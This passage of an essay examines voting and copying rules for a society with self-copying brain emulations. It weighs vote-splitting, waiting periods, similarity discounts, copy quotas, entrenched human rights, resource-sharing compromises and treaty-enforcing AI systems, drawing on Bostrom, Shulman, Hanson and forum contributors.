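| The first 100 people and the copies of 30 of them | 29.7 | 70.3 | 29.7% |
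| Their 100 children, none scanned, and the old copies | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Their 100 children, 30 of them scanned and copied, and the old copies | 59.7 | 70.3 | 46% |
| Their 100 grandchildren, 30 of them scanned and copied, and all older copies | 89.7 | 70.3 | 56% |

If people stop being scanned, births reduce the emulated share of the vote. If each generation keeps being scanned, the dead continue to vote as emulations and their votes accumulate, so emulations have a majority by the third generation even though copying gains them no votes. Low birth rates speed this up. If there were only 70 children, and 30% of them had scans and 99 copies each, emulations would hold 51% of the votes in the second generation.

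A legislature could stop shared votes from accumulating by ending each one 100 years after the original's birth. But that would treat living citizens as dead, which would be hard to defend if medicine let biological humans live to vote at 120.

A rule that makes copies share one vote would also have to define a child. Someone might blend two emulations into a mind that is a copy of nobody, and claim a new vote for it. This loophole stays small without a ban if making such a mind is as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child. *Ideas wanted* proposed a rule for copies "electronic or flesh", which on a very strict reading would include children. Two parents with six children would then share two votes among eight people, and after the parents died each sibling would have a third of a vote for life. That would treat emulations and biological humans alike, but few electorates would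 accept it.

A clan also needs a way to cast its vote. If each member casts an equal fraction, a clan that splits 60 to 40 adds 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other. If the majority casts the whole vote, 51 copies can outvote the other 49 members, including the living original, and leave them with no say. Fractions are fairer, but they allow a new kind of fraud. A thief who stole a woman's scan, edited it to hold the opposite opinions and ran 99 copies would control 99% of her vote. Only copies she had authorised should share it, so the state would have to keep a register of copies.

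Vote-splitting is the most effective voting rule against mass copying, but it could also be very harsh on emulations. If Hanson is right that about 1,000 clans would do most of the work, ten billion emulations from those clans would share 1,000 votes, while biological humans would have 200 million.

### Making copies wait

A waiting period gives each copy a full vote, but only after it has lived apart from its original for some time. This prevents anyone from making copies in the last weeks of a campaign to gain votes. The wait is also meant to let copies grow into different people before they vote. *Ideas wanted* doubts that they would, because someone could design emulations that stayed alike, and competition would favour such emulations.

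While the emulated population is growing, a waiting period delays an emulated majority but does not prevent it. In the earlier example, 1,000 emulations double every year in a country with 200 million biological voters. They reach 200 million after about 18 years, and an 18-year wait postpones their voting majority to about year 36.

In the meantime, nearly all of them can't vote. The population doubles 18 times during the wait, so only one emulation in about 262,000 is old enough. By year 36 there would be about 69 trillion emulations, though hardware would surely run out first. But even at a modest growth rate, with the number of emulations doubling every six years, seven out of eight would be waiting at any time. An ordinary-looking voting age would therefore leave a huge majority without a vote for as long as growth lasted.

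### Discounts for similarity

Another rule would give less weight to voters who closely resemble one another. A million identical copies would then count as roughly one voter, and their combined weight would grow as they diverged. This avoids a problem with vote-splitting, which still gives two copies half a vote each after 50 years of separate lives.

Such a discount could use a formula from survey statistics. If *n* copies have an average similarity *s*, running from 0 for strangers to 1 for identical minds, they count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*) voters. A clan of a million would get about two votes at a similarity of 0.5 and about 100 at 0.01, so even slight similarity would greatly reduce a large clan's voting power.

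Clans could cheat by changing traits that don't matter to them. A movement could give each copy a random favourite colour, taste in music and hobby while leaving its politics unchanged. One contributor to *Ideas wanted* thought that any required percentage of divergence would be too easy to hack. Officials could measure political opinions directly, but then they would be inspecting voters' minds and penalising people for agreeing. Another contributor remarked that if a government dictates how copies must differ so that they will vote differently, it might as well drop voting and set the policy itself.

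In another version of the idea from the same discussion, people would not elect a leader but would each contribute some memories, such as a parent's experience of losing a child, to a composite mind that governs for them. Copies of one person would mostly contribute the same memories, which the makers would merge, so copying would add little influence. A rich clan could get around this by having its copies live many different lives. It also isn't clear that a mind built from millions of people's memories would be sane or fair.

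### Weighting votes by speed

An emulation running at ten times human speed would experience a four-year government as 40 years, so a contributor to *Ideas wanted* asked whether it should get ten times the voting power. Weighting votes by speed would remove one reason to make copies before an election, because slowing one fast mind down to make room for 1,000 copies would no longer add votes.

In effect, though, the rule gives one vote per unit of computing power. One person in the discussion summarized it as "more power to rich people". Another replied that rich people already have cheaper ways to buy influence, which may be true but doesn't justify the rule. *Plurality*, a book on technology and democracy, gives examples of weighted voting where treating voters equally would be inappropriate, such as one vote per share in a company. A country that allocated votes by computing power would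 follow much the same principle. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* rejects proof of work, a method that allocates influence in computer networks by computing effort, because people can buy that influence.

It might be worth keeping a narrower rule that gives minds running slower than humans a proportionally smaller vote and gives nobody more than one vote. A sponsor who ran a million copies at a thousandth of human speed would then collect a thousand votes instead of a million. The rule would not reduce the votes of copies running at human speed.

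### One vote per living body

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* describes a way to give each person one vote without checking who anyone is. People gather in an enclosed area, and organisers close the entrances at a deadline. As each person leaves, an organiser scans one code they carry and issues one anonymous voting token. The organisers publish the list of tokens, and anybody present can compare its length with the size of the crowd. Events in different places happen at the same time so that nobody can attend two.

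The scheme works because people "(at present)" have one body each. If only living human bodies counted, copying emulations would add no votes. A clan could try to pay biological humans to vote its way, but the scheme includes a moment of enforced privacy meant to defeat bribery and coercion.

The scheme disadvantages people who have left their bodies. It is designed to let a woman with complete amnesia recover her vote because she still has a body, but an emulation who remembers every election since she was 18 would have no vote. For anyone who thinks that a person can survive as an emulation, this means that people would lose their right to vote by undergoing a medical procedure.

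Admitting robot bodies would soften the rule and partly defeat it. If a robot cost $20,000, a million votes would cost $20 billion, compared with $480 million to run a million copies through a 20-day wait at $1 an hour each. The higher cost would discourage a campaign donor, but a company that already owned a million warehouse robots could send them all to the next event with a different copy in each.

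### Policing the number of copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a quota on copies as an alternative to the bond for each copy's upkeep. Both rules limit the population, so unlike voting rules, they could protect wages and public funds as well as elections.

A successful quota would also create a strong reason to break it, because scarcity keeps wages high. If an emulation earned $10 an hour and cost one cent an hour to run, the owner of an unlicensed copy that worked around the clock could take about $87,000 a year from it. The copy would fit on a private computer, perhaps in another country.

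Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers. To make this less intrusive, they suggest using a digital inspector, which could search a machine with full access, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. If the inspector's source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. They also warn that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

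The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked in *Ideas wanted* how much of democracy could survive copying, and one unnamed contributor replied that governments would face a dilemma. Many people will want copies, and anyone rich enough can run them. If the government denies rights to unlicensed copies, it creates an enormous class of people without a vote. If it grants full rights to every copy, it has to stop unlicensed copies from existing, which means brutally repressing an underworld of hidden minds. The contributor compared this with copyright, since governments already struggle to stop people from copying software, and argued that effective control of mind-copying would end free software and eliminate hardware outside government control.

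The dilemma is real, but full rights and no rights are not the only options. A state could protect an unlicensed copy from deletion and slavery from its first day, let it own property, and withhold the vote for some years. It could punish the person who made the copy instead of the copy. Bostrom and Shulman allow for something like this when they suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. The copies would still be second-class citizens, but they would have far more protection than they would with no rights.

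Finding a punishment that deters illegal copying is harder. A contributor suggested that anyone who makes an illegal copy should have to give the copy her property, titles and rights. This would deter an emulation who cared mainly about her original self. Others objected that an emulation has no reason to prefer either of the two resulting minds, and that if she made 100 copies before anyone stopped her, each might inherit too little to live on.

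Vote-splitting makes policing copying less urgent, because an unlicensed copy adds no votes. However, it leads to a milder form of the dilemma's first outcome, because each copy in the example of 100 people has a hundredth of an unscanned neighbour's vote. The state would also still need to police copying if every copy could claim a basic income.

Some contributors thought no moderate solution would last. One had seen only two workable ways to prevent unlimited copying: a single AI that controls everything, or a single ruler with a monopoly on making computers. Either would prevent an emulated majority from ruling, but would also end democracy for everyone.

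### Would we accept the rule for ourselves?

Shulman and Bostrom test an arrangement between humans and digital minds by asking whether we would accept it if both groups were biological. For voting and copying rules, this means asking how we would treat humans who could duplicate themselves. If a restriction would be acceptable for such people, Shulman and Bostrom think it may be acceptable for digital minds too. They warn against applying the test carelessly to minds very unlike ours, but emulations are similar enough to us for the comparison to be useful.

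| Rule | The equivalent for humans who could duplicate themselves | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vote-splitting | A woman shares her vote with her duplicates | Acceptable at first, less so after decades apart |
| Waiting period | A duplicate waits for the vote, as an immigrant does | Acceptable if the wait is short |
| Similarity discount | Identical twins get less than two votes | Unacceptable |
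| Speed weighting | People who think ten times as fast get ten votes | Unacceptable |
| One vote per human body | Every duplicate has a body and votes | No protection against copying |
| Quota or bond | People need a permit or a deposit to duplicate themselves | Acceptable if duplicates aren't punished |

The verdicts are guesses about what most people would say. The row on bodies is the most revealing. That rule would not restrict duplicated humans at all, so it would restrict emulations only because of what they are made of.

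The answer also depends on when someone applies the test. A woman deciding today whether to permit duplication would probably agree to share her vote with her duplicates, since she loses nothing unless she makes some. A duplicate who has been a separate person for 20 years might feel very differently. In the example, someone who didn't know which of the 3,070 minds she would be would have good reason to reject vote-splitting, because she would have a 97% chance of being an emulation. The test works best as a check on whether biological humans are claiming a privilege they wouldn't grant to others, and it can't show that copies would consent.

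### Separate territories

Emulations and biological humans could instead govern themselves separately. Biological humans might keep all or part of Earth, while emulations got other territory and perhaps everything beyond Earth. Each group could visit, work and trade in the other's territory but not vote there. The number of emulations would then no longer affect human elections, and neither group would have to decide how many votes a clan deserves.

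The arrangement would split families, since a woman who had her brain scanned would become a foreigner to her husband. Keeping emulations at a distance would also be expensive. In 1994 Hanson argued that everyone could do better by accepting emulations, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them. A human government that wanted their tax revenue might let data centres back in. Once millions of emulations lived and worked permanently in its territory, they would have a strong claim to vote.

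The more serious problem is the balance of power between the territories. Powerful countries often, but not always, leave weaker neighbours alone out of respect for international norms. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the overwhelming majority of resources lie in outer space, so existing territorial arrangements do not provide a stable framework. A society with access to those resources could quickly grow until societies without it were powerless in a conflict, and coercing them would then take little effort. Giving space to emulations and Earth to humans would create this imbalance. Emulations could not outvote humans on Earth, but humans would depend on the goodwill of a far stronger neighbour.

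### Rights that a majority can't remove

All democracies set limits on what a majority can decide, according to *December’s Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023), a blog post about redesigning political institutions. A constitution could guarantee biological humans food, clean air, access to courts and some share of public resources, and make these guarantees very hard to amend.

The usual method is to require a supermajority, but that fails if every copy votes, because emulated minds' 97% share would far exceed the two-thirds or three-quarters that constitutions usually require. A better method would count emulated and biological voters separately and require a majority in each group. Similarly, under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. *Plurality* mentions a different kind of group weighting, in which federal bodies such as the European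 Union weight members' votes by population. That would do little for biological humans once they were the smaller group.

If biological humans could veto every law, a small minority would rule, so the veto would have to be limited to a short list of protected subjects. Even well-chosen protections could weaken without being amended. Emulated voters could elect the officials who appoint judges, and those judges could interpret "adequate food" as enough calories to prevent death. Inflation could make a guaranteed sum worthless. Biological humans would be safer if they chose some of the judges and were guaranteed a percentage of resources instead of a fixed sum.

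### A share for each side

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that would give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They value it partly as a hedge, because nobody yet knows which moral view is right or which group will prevail.

Both sides might agree to the compromise in advance because each would risk losing everything in a winner-takes-all contest. Suppose each side rates getting everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, an ordinary human would rate the compromise at 0.9 or more, and someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would rate it at 0.9999. The human should then prefer the compromise to the contest unless her chance of winning is above 90%, and the maximiser should prefer it unless his chance is above 99.99%.

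In later work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest minimum shares for humanity, with less confidence in the larger ones. They suggest that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life and one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and perhaps a stake in a 10% share controlled by present-day humanity as a whole. The 0.01% share in the compromise would give each of eight billion people about 12 quadrillionths, and the 10% share would be 1,000 times as large. Bostrom and Shulman don't derive these figures from a theory, and the gap between them would leave a lot of room for bargaining.

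The deal is much weaker after the outcome is known. Once digital minds have all the power, they no longer risk losing, so the argument from arithmetic gives them no reason to keep their side of the deal. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that describing a good compromise is easier than stopping one party from later overriding the other's interests.

### Minds designed to keep the bargain

One solution they consider is to ensure that most digital minds want to keep the agreement. The founding population would consist mainly of minds with good lives who support human rights and property, and who design later generations to support them too. Emulated minds could then become a majority without threatening humans, because they would vote for the protections.

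Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering someone's consent is objectionable in itself. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to editing an embryo's genes for obedience, since this bypasses the child's own mind. The worry is partly that the child would suffer inner conflict, perhaps sacrificing too much out of intense guilt about disappointing her parents. Shulman and Bostrom think designers might avoid this in digital minds by building them to be more unified, or by adding respect for humans with a "light touch". This may work for an AI built from scratch, but an emulation already has a complete human personality, and a new loyalty could easily conflict with the rest of it. Shulman and Bostrom also say that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds when someone has engineered that consent.

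Choosing carefully whom to scan would raise fewer objections than editing their copies. A government could first license scans of people with long records of keeping promises to weaker parties, but it could not guarantee that their copies would feel the same after a thousand subjective years.

Competition could also undo the design. Suppose 90% of emulations support human rights and double every 31 days, because honouring those rights slows their growth slightly, while the other 10% double every 30 days. The supporters would lose their majority in about eight years. To prevent this, they would have to use their majority early to limit everyone's copying, which brings back the problem of policing.

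### Machines that enforce a treaty

Bostrom and Shulman also describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build to enforce an agreement. Because software can be copied exactly, a treaty could have any number of enforcers with the same commitment to it. The bots could also apply terms that depend on judgment and that people find hard to write into a contract, such as a promise not to tax human food unfairly.

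Both parties would have to trust the machine that enforces their agreement. They could build it together, but this fails if one party can't detect a flaw the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design it and the more skilled party could inspect it. This fails if the less skilled party can't build anything capable enough, and Bostrom and Shulman think many of these "treaty bots" would need at least human-level intelligence. Biological humans negotiating with emulations 1,000 times as fast would almost certainly be the less skilled party, so they would need to design the machine before the gap in skill became too wide.

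Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that voting rules don't remove the other advantages of digital minds, such as speed, merging and self-improvement. Society would also have to forbid most of these or attach drawbacks to them, such as a loss of mental privacy. He thinks enforcing these restrictions would require a legal system run by an AI that is at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation and well aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what is best for people. Such a system could protect biological humans, but political power would then belong to it, or to whoever could change its instructions.

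In *Ideas wanted*, one contributor proposed running much of the state as open-source software, and another objected that whoever controls the program is in charge. The reply was that open-source software helps for the same reason that writing laws in books does. Written rules restrain officials mainly because other people will resist officials who ignore them. Treaty bots could do some of this resisting if they controlled enough force. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the same technology could enforce tyrannical rule just as permanently.

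### When the majority changes

A later legislature may repeal any rule that an earlier one makes. Vote-splitting would last for a while because emulations would lack the votes to end it, but in the table of generations they hold 56% of the vote by the third generation, which is enough. If they then gave every copy a full vote, the example's 8,910 emulations would have 99% of the vote and its 100 biological humans could not restore vote-splitting by themselves.

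Not every emulation would gain from repealing vote-splitting. Under the rule, an emulation who had never copied herself would have a full vote, while each member of a clan of a million would have a millionth of one. If a million people became emulations and never copied themselves, they would have 1,000 times as many votes as Hanson's 1,000 giant clans. Repeal would reduce them to a tiny minority, as it would biological humans, so both groups would have a strong reason to defend the rule. A government that wanted vote-splitting to last should therefore encourage many people to become emulations but discourage them from making large numbers of copies.

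Scheduling elections by calendar time also helps. Fast emulations may live through many subjective generations between two elections, but they get only one chance to repeal a law by ordinary voting. If the chance of repeal were 2% at each election, with elections every four years, the cumulative chance over a century would be about 40%. That is still high, but much lower than if the same risk recurred with every subjective generation. However, once emulations controlled the legislature, they could shorten its term.

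Voting rules carry another risk if they depart too far from the real balance of power. Elections keep the peace partly because the losers can see that they would probably lose a fight as well. Ten billion emulations with 1,000 votes and control of most of the economy might conclude that they would win one. In the comments on *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that societies have become more equal as technology has made sabotage more effective, and that an advanced society can't risk having even a few skilled people who are furious about their position. The commenter he was answering suspected that this might not apply to emulations, since the authorities could switch troublemakers off or copy them less often. Those measures would work only while someone other than the emulations controlled the hardware.

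Permanent protections could not be repealed, even if they turned out to be mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman call for ultra-stable protections against expropriation but advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. A legislature could try to satisfy both concerns by permanently protecting only physical safety and a livelihood, while leaving copying limits and the weight of votes open to revision. Future judges would still have to decide what counts as a livelihood, and an emulated majority might choose those judges.
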